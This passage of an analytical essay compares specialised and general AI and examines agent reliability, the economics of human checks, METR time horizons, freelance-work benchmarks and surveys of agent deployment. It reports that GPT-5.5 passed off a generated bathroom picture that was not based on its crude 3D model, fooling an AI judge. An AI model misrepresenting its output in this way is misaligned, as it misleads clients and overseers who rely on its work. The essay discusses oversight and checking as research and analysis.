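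Two months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) called it an open question how well general models could analyse financial text. Published results soon showed that GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, outperformed BloombergGPT on several public financial tests.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) documents a similar change in more detail. OpenAI took o1, a general reasoning model, and turned it into o1-ioi, a specialist for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It then compared both with an early version of o3, its next general model, using ratings from the contest website Codeforces:

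| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi: o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy for choosing answers | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The full strategy took a lot of engineering. For the olympiad, o1-ioi split each problem into its separately scored parts and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It ran them on test inputs, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, which placed it around the middle of the human contestants.

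When OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and the same limit of 50 submissions, it scored about 396, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360. Engineers submitted the 50 attempts on which it had done the most computing, rather than designing an elaborate strategy. In training, o3 had learned some useful techniques that engineers had not designed, such as writing a slow, simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

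Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, while moving to the next general model, o3, raised it by 1,051. The comparison shows that a specialised system's lead can be brief, but it can't show that generality itself helped, because OpenAI had trained o3 with far more computing power and probably on a great deal of code.

### Two medical studies with opposite results

Two studies from mid-2026 disagree about OpenEvidence, a specialised AI tool that many American doctors use to look up answers to clinical questions. The one that favoured general models began as a preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which tested OpenEvidence and a competitor, UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 benchmark items. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all did better.

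One reviewer wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the first version had "fundamental flaws". Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that reviewers objected that the general models had trained on the benchmarks' answers. The researchers therefore added 100 questions based on ones doctors had asked. Twelve doctors graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and newer general models again scored higher.

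Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions in the doctors' own specialties, also without seeing which system had written each answer. On accuracy, the share of comparisons that OpenEvidence won was 25 percentage points higher than the share it lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21 points.

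Each study took its real-world questions from users of the kind of tool that performed better in it. According to Jean Feng's group, the questions that favoured general models came from an organisation's internal version of ChatGPT, while the group's own questions came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may well ask the two tools different questions. On questions from a public benchmark, OpenEvidence still led by 14 points on accuracy, so the source of the questions probably explains only part of its lead.

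There are other reasons to be cautious about the result favouring specialised systems. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it contacted completed the survey. Those who did typically spent about two minutes on each pair of answers. They also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which hurt GPT-5.5 because its answers were usually shorter. OpenEvidence accuses the other study's researchers of hiding a plan to build a competing product, but the researchers say they made the required disclosures.

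Neither study compared specialised and general training while keeping the rest of the product the same. Jean Feng's group attributes OpenEvidence's advantage to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, and a company could do much of that with a general model. The studies also did not measure whether patients did better. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre and took no part in the first study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple matters such as drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

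### Why general models catch up

Skills transfer between tasks. Answering a question about finance or medicine takes language, arithmetic and logic, which a model can learn from text on almost any subject. Narrow training may even weaken these skills. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, and suggests that some may have lost general reasoning ability during their medical training. The researchers warn that the models also differed in age and size, so the results don't prove that medical training is useless.

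Good prompting can sometimes replace specialised training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that selects relevant worked examples for each question, has a general model write out its reasoning, and combines its answers across different orderings of the options. Without further medical training, the model matched or beat specialised models on standard medical benchmarks. But this doesn't make a general model good enough for clinical use. The same article cites a test of 95 language models on 87 tasks from real clinical data, in which even the strongest commercial models were unreliable.

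General models also spread their training costs over many jobs. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and companies use it for 10,000 different jobs, or $100,000 per job. A specialised model that cost $1 million to train would be a thousand times cheaper overall, but ten times as expensive for its one job. A small specialised model can be cheaper to run, though, so a company that processes millions of images a day may soon recover the cost of training one.

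The data needed to train a specialised model may not exist or may be unfit to use. For example, a police force that wanted to sort reports of a new type of fraud would have few past cases to train on. By contrast, Relins and Birks point out that directing a general model to a new task takes little more than writing a prompt.

Specialised models have the best prospects where somebody has good data that general models lack, success is easy to measure, and the job is large enough to justify the effort. Predicting protein structures met these conditions, but a lot of office work doesn't.

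### Restricting a model that already exists

A restricted application avoids most of these costs because another company has already paid to develop the general abilities it relies on. A developer building a refund agent for an airline starts with an existing model that can already read a complaint and write a polite reply. The developer then writes instructions, connects the model to the ticketing system and programs checks that block forbidden actions.

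An unrestricted agent may take even less work to set up, because the developer can give the same model a web browser and a company login and let it work out how to use the company's systems. Restrictions need extra engineering and can reduce performance. Hong and colleagues' medical-records agent, for example, performed worse with narrower tools.

An agent that a company can trust is easier to produce when its application is restricted. The claim that specialised systems are easier to build therefore holds for restricted applications if "build" includes making the system dependable, but it is doubtful if "build" only means getting the system to do the job at all.

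Developers need an existing general model to build restricted applications, but they don't necessarily need a more powerful one. If governments capped the computing power for new systems, as Aguirre wants, and set the cap above today's models, developers could keep making applications from those models for years. They would lose the improvement that comes from replacing an application's model with a better one.

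### A market that kept its specialists

Even when a general model does all the work, it may do better in several narrow roles than in one broad role. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where AI agents bid for the right to act at each step of a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from its own action, so an agent can make money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to take over. The system removes agents that run out of money and makes modified copies of rich ones.

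One test used questions about companies' financial filings. Each specialist agent had only one of four tools, such as web search. After 30 training tasks, the market of specialists answered 60% of questions correctly, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four tools.

Qi and colleagues then gave a generalist agent every tool and added it to the market to see whether it would take over. Its copies multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell to a single agent. Two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The specialists' instructions had become more precise, while the generalist had collected broad instructions for many situations.

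This is weak evidence for specialised models. Every agent was the same general model with a different prompt, so the specialists were closer to restricted applications. The generalist also failed in only one set of financial tasks, and a stronger model might have coped better with broad instructions. The specialists' advantage was less consistent elsewhere in the study. On a mathematics benchmark, their best run scored 57.0%, compared with the 51.9% reported for the unrestricted model, but their average run scored 43.9%.

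The result is more useful as design advice. A company that already has a general model may get better work from it by dividing a job into small roles.

### What makes work routine

People who recommend narrow AI often have routine work in mind. Economists usually take their definition of routine work from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, so skilled work, including much bookkeeping, could count as routine. Driving through city traffic did not, because drivers cannot spell out everything they do.

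Autor, Levy and Murnane studied American work from 1960 to 1998 and found that computerisation was associated with a shift from routine tasks towards problem-solving and communication, concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Their definition of routine tasks explains well which tasks are easy to automate with ordinary software. Machine learning has weakened the link between a task being routine and being easy to automate, because a system can now learn from examples what no programmer could write down. Robotaxis, for example, drive through city traffic, though only after years of expensive development.

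Acemoglu, who also favours domain-specific applications on safety grounds, proposed a different test in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He considers a task easy for AI to learn if success can be measured reliably and the link between actions and outcomes is fairly simple. Boiling an egg is easy by this test, but diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because the right answer depends on the patient's circumstances and the doctor may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. An AI would have to learn diagnosis largely by copying doctors, so Acemoglu expected it to do about as well as an average doctor.

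Olympiad programming meets neither account's conditions for an easy task. Nobody can write down a procedure for solving new problems, and the link between a line of code and the final score is not simple. But computers can check a finished program automatically, which gave OpenAI a reliable reward for reinforcement learning. For current AI, an automatic check on the result may therefore matter more than a fixed procedure.

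Language models have also done better at diagnosis than we would expect if they only copied an average doctor. GPT-4 scored well above the doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues. But that trial used written cases with agreed answers, which doctors don't have when they see a patient.

### An invoice and its exceptions

A job that looks routine can include a lot of work that isn't. A wholesaler might receive 10,000 invoices a year. In the ordinary case, a supplier bills it for 40 boxes at the agreed price. Software reads the invoice, finds the purchase order and the delivery record, confirms that all three match and schedules the payment. Businesses were automating this long before they had language models.

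Other invoices are harder:

- The supplier delivered 38 boxes and billed for 40. Software can detect the difference, but whether to pay in part, wait or complain may depend on what somebody in the warehouse agreed by phone.
- One invoice covers three orders and includes a discount that a manager promised in an email.
- The supplier has billed twice for the same delivery, with a different invoice number each time.
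- Everything matches, but the invoice gives new bank details. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a year, with 50 kinds of exception that each affect one invoice in 500. Each kind would come up about 20 times a year, too rarely to provide much training data or to justify writing a special rule. Together they would affect about 1,000 invoices. If a clerk spends two minutes on an ordinary invoice and 20 minutes on an exception, the ordinary invoices take 300 hours a year and the exceptions take 333. Software that handled every ordinary invoice perfectly would process 90% of the invoices but save less than half of the clerk's time.

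A general model could help with some of the rest by finding the manager's email, working out the discount and drafting a reply to the supplier, even if the wholesaler had never had a similar case. A model trained only on the company's past invoices would have very little relevant data to use. The wholesaler therefore has a reason to use a general model in a job that seemed ideal for a narrow one.

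The changed bank details are the most dangerous exception because the rest of the invoice is correct. Software that compares only quantities and prices will pay it, and the wholesaler may not find out until the real supplier asks for its money.

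## How much reliability assistance and autonomy require

Software that handles 99 out of 100 invoices correctly may be reliable enough to pay suppliers unattended, depending on how much it does before anyone checks its work, how much harm an error could do, and whether the reviewer would notice it. An assistive system can be useful with a much higher error rate than an autonomous one, but only if its errors are easy to find.

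### How errors accumulate

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error spoils the job. The job then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time is fairly dependable on short tasks but fails most 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of those, it would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 0.1% per step.

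Frequent review reduces the work an agent has to redo but takes more of the reviewer's time. Suppose a reviewer checks the work after every ten steps, catches every error and has the agent redo the faulty block. At 99% reliability per step, the 100-step job then takes about 111 steps on average, with 11 checks. If the reviewer checks only at the end and the agent has to restart the whole job after any error, it takes about 273 steps but fewer than three checks. Companies seem to have settled on short blocks. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of agents in commercial use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

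The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that repair their own mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 99%, fixing half of the errors raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%, and fixing nine in ten raises it to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes much of the recent progress on long tasks to greater reliability and better ability to adapt to mistakes.

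When Ritchie's group at the data company Surge AI tested models as customer-service agents in a simulated online computer shop, it saw that the ability to recover from errors made a difference. One customer asked about graphics cards made by "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as odd, searched by product name instead and found them.

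The three models that failed made the same mistake, which is a problem for using one model to check another. If their errors were independent, a second model would usually catch what the first one missed. But a second model that also relies on the empty search result will approve the wrong answer.

Errors can also be correlated within one agent's work. Suppose software processes invoices in batches of 100 and gets 1% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, about 63% of batches contain at least one. If they all come from a single misunderstanding, such as reading the wrong column throughout a batch, 99 batches in 100 are perfect and every invoice in the other is wrong. A clerk who checked five random invoices from each batch would always catch the ruined batch, but would catch a lone error only one time in 20. Correlation therefore raises the chance of completing a long job perfectly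 above pⁿ, and makes the failures worse but easier to spot.

Average success rates don't distinguish a predictable agent from an erratic one. Two agents might each complete 60% of their tasks. If one always succeeds at the same six kinds of task out of ten, a company could give it only those and let it work unsupervised. If the other has a 60% chance of success at any kind of task, it would succeed in all of eight attempts at the same task less than 2% of the time. τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test that Hong and colleagues used, measures whether an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts. Ritchie and colleagues note that the results raised considerable doubts about reliability.

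In a test of 150 tasks, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40%. Weaker models often failed at basic tool use, for example by entering "gold" as a customer's ID number when asked for customers with gold status. Stronger models mostly failed at common sense. When asked which tickets were really about returns, GPT-5 left out a customer who wanted a refund for a package that had just arrived. These models date from 2025 and better ones exist, but the change in the type of error matters for supervision. Ordinary software can reject an invalid ID number, but someone has to read the ticket to notice that GPT-5 misunderstood it.

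### When a check pays

Let L be the cost of an undetected error, C the cost of a check, and d the share of errors that a check catches. Without a check, the average loss per task is (1 − p)L, where p is now the chance that the whole task comes out right. With a check, the average cost is C + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking pays when

C < (1 − p)dL.

The table applies this to invoices, with a check that costs $10.

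| Chance the work is right | Cost of an undetected error | Share of errors caught | Average loss the check prevents | Worth $10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $500 | 80% | $20 | Yes |
| 99% | $500 | 80% | $4 | No |
| 99% | $5,000 | 80% | $40 | Yes |
| 95% | $500 | 30% | $7.50 | No |

If an error costs $500 and a reviewer catches 80% of errors, checking costs more than it saves once the software is right more than 97.5% of the time. If an error costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 99.75%. The reliability that autonomy requires therefore depends on the job, and an agent reliable enough to reorder office supplies may be far from reliable enough to approve loans.

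The last row of the table may be the easiest for a manager to misread. The reviewer catches so few errors that the check isn't worth its cost, but that doesn't make the work any safer, so removing the reviewer makes sense only if the unchecked work is acceptable. The software loses an average of $25 per invoice without the check, and the total is $27.50 with it. If a clerk could do the job by hand for $15 and made mistakes 1% of the time, the total would be $20, which is less than using the software either way.

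Better software can also reduce d, since reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare. If a company improved its software from 95% to 99% and its reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 30%, it would be paying $10 per check to prevent an average of $1.50 in losses. It would then be sensible to stop checking, provided that errors really cost only $500.

Mistakes often cost more than the company itself pays. Suppose a mistake costs the company $500 and its customers $4,500. At 99% reliability, the check costs $10 and prevents $40 of harm on average, but it saves the company only $4, so the company will be tempted to skip it. Liability rules can correct this by making the company pay for the whole loss. The formula also uses an average, so it's a poor guide when a rare error could bankrupt the company or kill someone.

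The formula omits the time it takes to fix errors and the risk that reviewers will "correct" work that was right. Both make checking less attractive. But nobody has to check everything. Suppose the software makes ten errors in every 1,000 invoices, eight of them among the 100 unusual invoices. Checking an unusual invoice prevents $32 of losses on average, and checking an ordinary one prevents less than $1. A company that sends only the unusual invoices to a clerk gets most of the benefit for a tenth of the cost, but the software must be able to identify them, including any that are correct except for the bank details.

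### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of how reliability falls on longer tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

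An agent with a five-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate also fails some shorter tasks, so it can't be trusted with every task that takes less than five hours.

Equal gains on this scale may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

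### Testing a constant failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/h. This chance equals 0.8 when t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h, so any agent's 80% horizon should be roughly a third of its 50% horizon.

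METR's estimates make it possible to test this. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, relays the figures for o3 and GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

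The model overestimated the 80% horizon each time, by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by only seven minutes. Anyone who wanted to leave an agent alone with a task would have seen much less progress than the 50% horizon suggested.

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent may fail some short tasks almost every time because they need a skill it lacks, and complete some long ones easily. For Opus 4.5, the two published horizons imply a 31% chance of success on tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would give 6%. Ord's assumption could still be right for any one task, but the failure rate would have to vary from task to task, so a single rate for an agent doesn't fit METR's whole collection.

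Many businesses would want 99% reliability before removing supervision, but the tests contain too few tasks and too few repeated runs to measure success rates that high. Estimates of how long a task an agent could complete with 99% reliability therefore depend almost entirely on which curve is used. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives about four minutes, while METR's curve, extended in the same way, gives about seven seconds.

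### Why the longest horizons are doubtful

Newer models have much longer horizons. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. That is nearly nine times the figure for Opus 4.5, so the 80% horizon has also grown quickly, but it is still at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

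In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. Finding the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires many tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its updated collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete. The collection had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of them, and the other times were estimates.

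*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end is about what Opus 4.5 had already achieved, and the upper end is more than a working week. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so unrealistic that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, the agent never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks penalize a single mistake.

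The last difference matters most to the case for autonomy. An agent that breaks a program can often read the error message and try again, and METR gives it full credit if the final version works. An agent that pays a fraudster may not get a second try. Success rates on tasks that allow retries therefore overstate how reliable the same agent would be on work where errors are permanent. Still, a model that fails half of the tidy tasks is unlikely to do better on messy ones, so Witkin goes too far in saying that we learn almost nothing from the results.

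Naam has tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. He calculates that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths extrapolated from a general index of AI capability were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He had already raised the 16-minute figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

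Some of that gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and METR thought a specialist who knew the project might be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam also compares real results with an extrapolation, rather than testing one model on both kinds of task, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. The direction of the gap is better supported. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

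METR has since added longer and more open-ended work to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design a new test of AI for METR's researchers to grade. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The best models are improving at this kind of work. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

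Work that needs judgement is difficult for both assistance and autonomy. Developers cannot easily measure p when there is no agreed standard for a good answer, so they cannot show that an agent is reliable enough to work alone. A reviewer will also take longer over each check and miss more errors, which raises C and lowers d.

Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

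### Tests on whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete an entire freelance project. It uses samples of past work bought from freelancers, along with the instructions and files each had received from the client. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

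An AI agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Trained graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. They judge the project as a whole, because work could satisfy every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

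In October 2025 the best agent completed six of the 240 freelance projects, or 2.5%. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* from the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI. Fable 5's rate was initially reported as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that graders had results for only 218 projects when the American government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, it would still have scored 14.6%. With 240 projects, the measured rate could differ from the true rate by about five percentage points in either direction by chance alone.

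Better models probably account for most of the increase, but the test conditions also improved. In the first round, some agents had only one hour per project and little suitable software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The results show what each model could do with a generous set-up but don't isolate the effect of the model.

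The index also provides a good test of automated checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. It tuned the judge to match human grades on four older systems, then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects (about 43), while people accepted 6.3% (about 15). A client who relied on the judge would therefore have paid for at least 28 projects that people rejected, about two-thirds of those it approved.

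One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, untextured model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. A reviewer has to open the 3D file to discover the mismatch. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for tracking progress, but its catch rate on older models poorly predicted its catch rate on newer ones. A company that replaces the model in its product should measure d again, even if it keeps the same checker.

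### Tests that disagree about length

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the Remote Labor Index with two other tests of professional work. The best scores in February 2026 were very different:

| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly visual and audio projects | 29 hours | 4% |
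| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing in 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |

The time people need for the tasks doesn't explain this order, since models did much better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents even though GDPval tasks take people over three times as long. Experts design the APEX-Agents tasks to be hard for models, and the relevant files are mixed with irrelevant ones, whereas GDPval provides only what the task needs. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because GDPval counts a tie with a professional as a success, while an AI judge grades APEX-Agents against a list of required facts.

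In the Remote Labor Index, too, models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Models still cannot do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they can finish digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore rejects time horizons as a summary of its results. This is strong evidence against treating METR's horizons as a general measure of how much work an agent can do unsupervised.

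OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 tasks that involve operating ordinary software and websites, such as filing an insurance claim. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 464* that the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and that success fell sharply as tasks got longer. Agents had the most trouble when they needed to keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting information or adapt to changed requirements.

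The contrast with the freelance projects makes sense if length is a proxy for the number of places where an agent can go wrong. An insurance claim has many small steps that all have to be right, so something like pⁿ applies. An illustration may take a person days but contain few separate chances to fail. A buyer therefore needs to count dependent steps rather than hours. Scores on such tests can also go out of date quickly. The best score on the first OSWorld, whose tasks were far shorter, rose from about 30% to about 75% in the year to June 2026.

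### How a tool can fail most projects and still help

An automation rate of 15.8% sounds like a product that nobody should buy. For handing over whole projects, it may be. Suppose a client lets an agent attempt each project at cost A, pays C to check the result and hires a freelancer for H whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability q, this saves money only when A + C is less than qH. For the average $633 project, qH is about $100. The limit on Fable 5's spending was $150, so a client who used the full amount would lose money even if checking were free. (This assumes that the agent is as likely to succeed at expensive projects as at cheap ones.)

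The index has its own estimate of savings, called autoflation, which is the fall in the total cost of the 240 projects if clients used the cheapest successful method for each. Autoflation leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and on identifying them, so it is better read as an upper limit on clients' savings than as a forecast.

An assistive tool can save time without finishing the project. Say a designer needs 20 hours to produce a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a bathroom. An AI drafts the floor plan and layouts, which would have taken the designer eight hours, and the designer spends three hours checking and fixing them. The project now takes 15 hours. If the AI had submitted its work alone, graders would have counted the project as a failure.

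OSWorld 2.0 gives some idea of how much partial work a test can miss when it counts only fully completed tasks. The agent that fully completed 20.6% of tasks earned 54.8% of the available points when graders gave credit for parts. The scale gives no credit for effort, so more than half of the work was right, but somebody would have to find the rest and finish it. The agent's work could save that person a lot of time if the errors are easy to see, but none if finding them means repeating the whole task.

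Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to make AI more useful mainly as an assistant for isolated tasks, with people spending more of their time on planning, delegation and checking. Two limitations of the tests support this view. Each agent gets a single set of instructions and can't ask the client a question or show a draft, so the results understate what it could do with a person's help. The agent also doesn't have to consider the wider policies, processes and strategy that an employee may have to keep in mind, so the results overstate what it could do alone in a business.

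A low automation rate doesn't prove that a tool is a good assistant. A designer who passed GPT-5.5's bathroom picture to a builder would have been worse off than with no help. As with each invoice, the time saved by each piece of drafted work has to outweigh the time spent checking it plus the harm from errors that get through. A designer can check a floor plan with written dimensions fairly quickly with a tape measure.

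## Where each kind is in use

Most organisations that run AI agents build restricted applications and have a person check the results. Programmers give agents more freedom, so most of what researchers know about autonomous agents at work comes from software development.

### Agents with fixed jobs

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into use and surveyed 306 people who build them (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Their main results cover the 86 survey respondents whose systems were in production or on trial.

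In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers set the order of the work in advance. One agent prepares requests asking insurers to approve a patient's treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can choose its own approach only within each step. Another agent investigates computer failures and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the systems it examines. Only one of the 20 could explore freely, and it worked in a sandbox with automatic tests of its code.

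In the same survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Only 60 people answered that question, so the figure represents about 41 systems and has a margin of sampling error of about 12 percentage points. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks or from events about agents, and they described products built on 2025 models. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how developers work, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

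Hardly any of these teams had trained a specialised model from scratch. Seventeen of the 20 used commercial models whose weights are not public, and 14 did no further training. Teams said fine-tuning took a lot of work and they had to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. A few combined a specialised model with a general one, for example in chemistry. The narrow agents in this sample are therefore narrow mainly because the teams restricted general models, and few could exist without general AI.

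Chatbots are still more widespread than agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. About 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the business, and roughly 20% said it was scaling agents that widely. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one department rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22%.

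These figures are a weak measure of autonomy. A company counts as scaling agents if it does so in a single department, and across the whole sample, the share doing so in any one type of department was never much more than 12%. McKinsey defined an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps by itself, which could describe both a system that follows a fixed routine at an insurance company and a coding agent that works all night.

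### How often people are involved

Anthropic can directly observe agents that run on its models. For its February 2026 study, it examined nearly one million tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

A person was involved in 87% of tool calls for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% for very complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more independence.

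People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but agents that run without approval also do more unwanted work for people to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the product more from the start.

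Anthropic's measurements have several weaknesses:

- Claude classified the tool calls, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand.
- The study counted tool calls rather than products, so a long coding job counted many times.
- A customer might review the work later, where Anthropic could not see it. On the other hand, a person who clicks "approve" without reading would count as involved.
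- Anthropic sells agents and argues in the same study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

The Claude Code figures also predate Anthropic's August change to the default setting, so the share of sessions without manual approval is probably much higher now.

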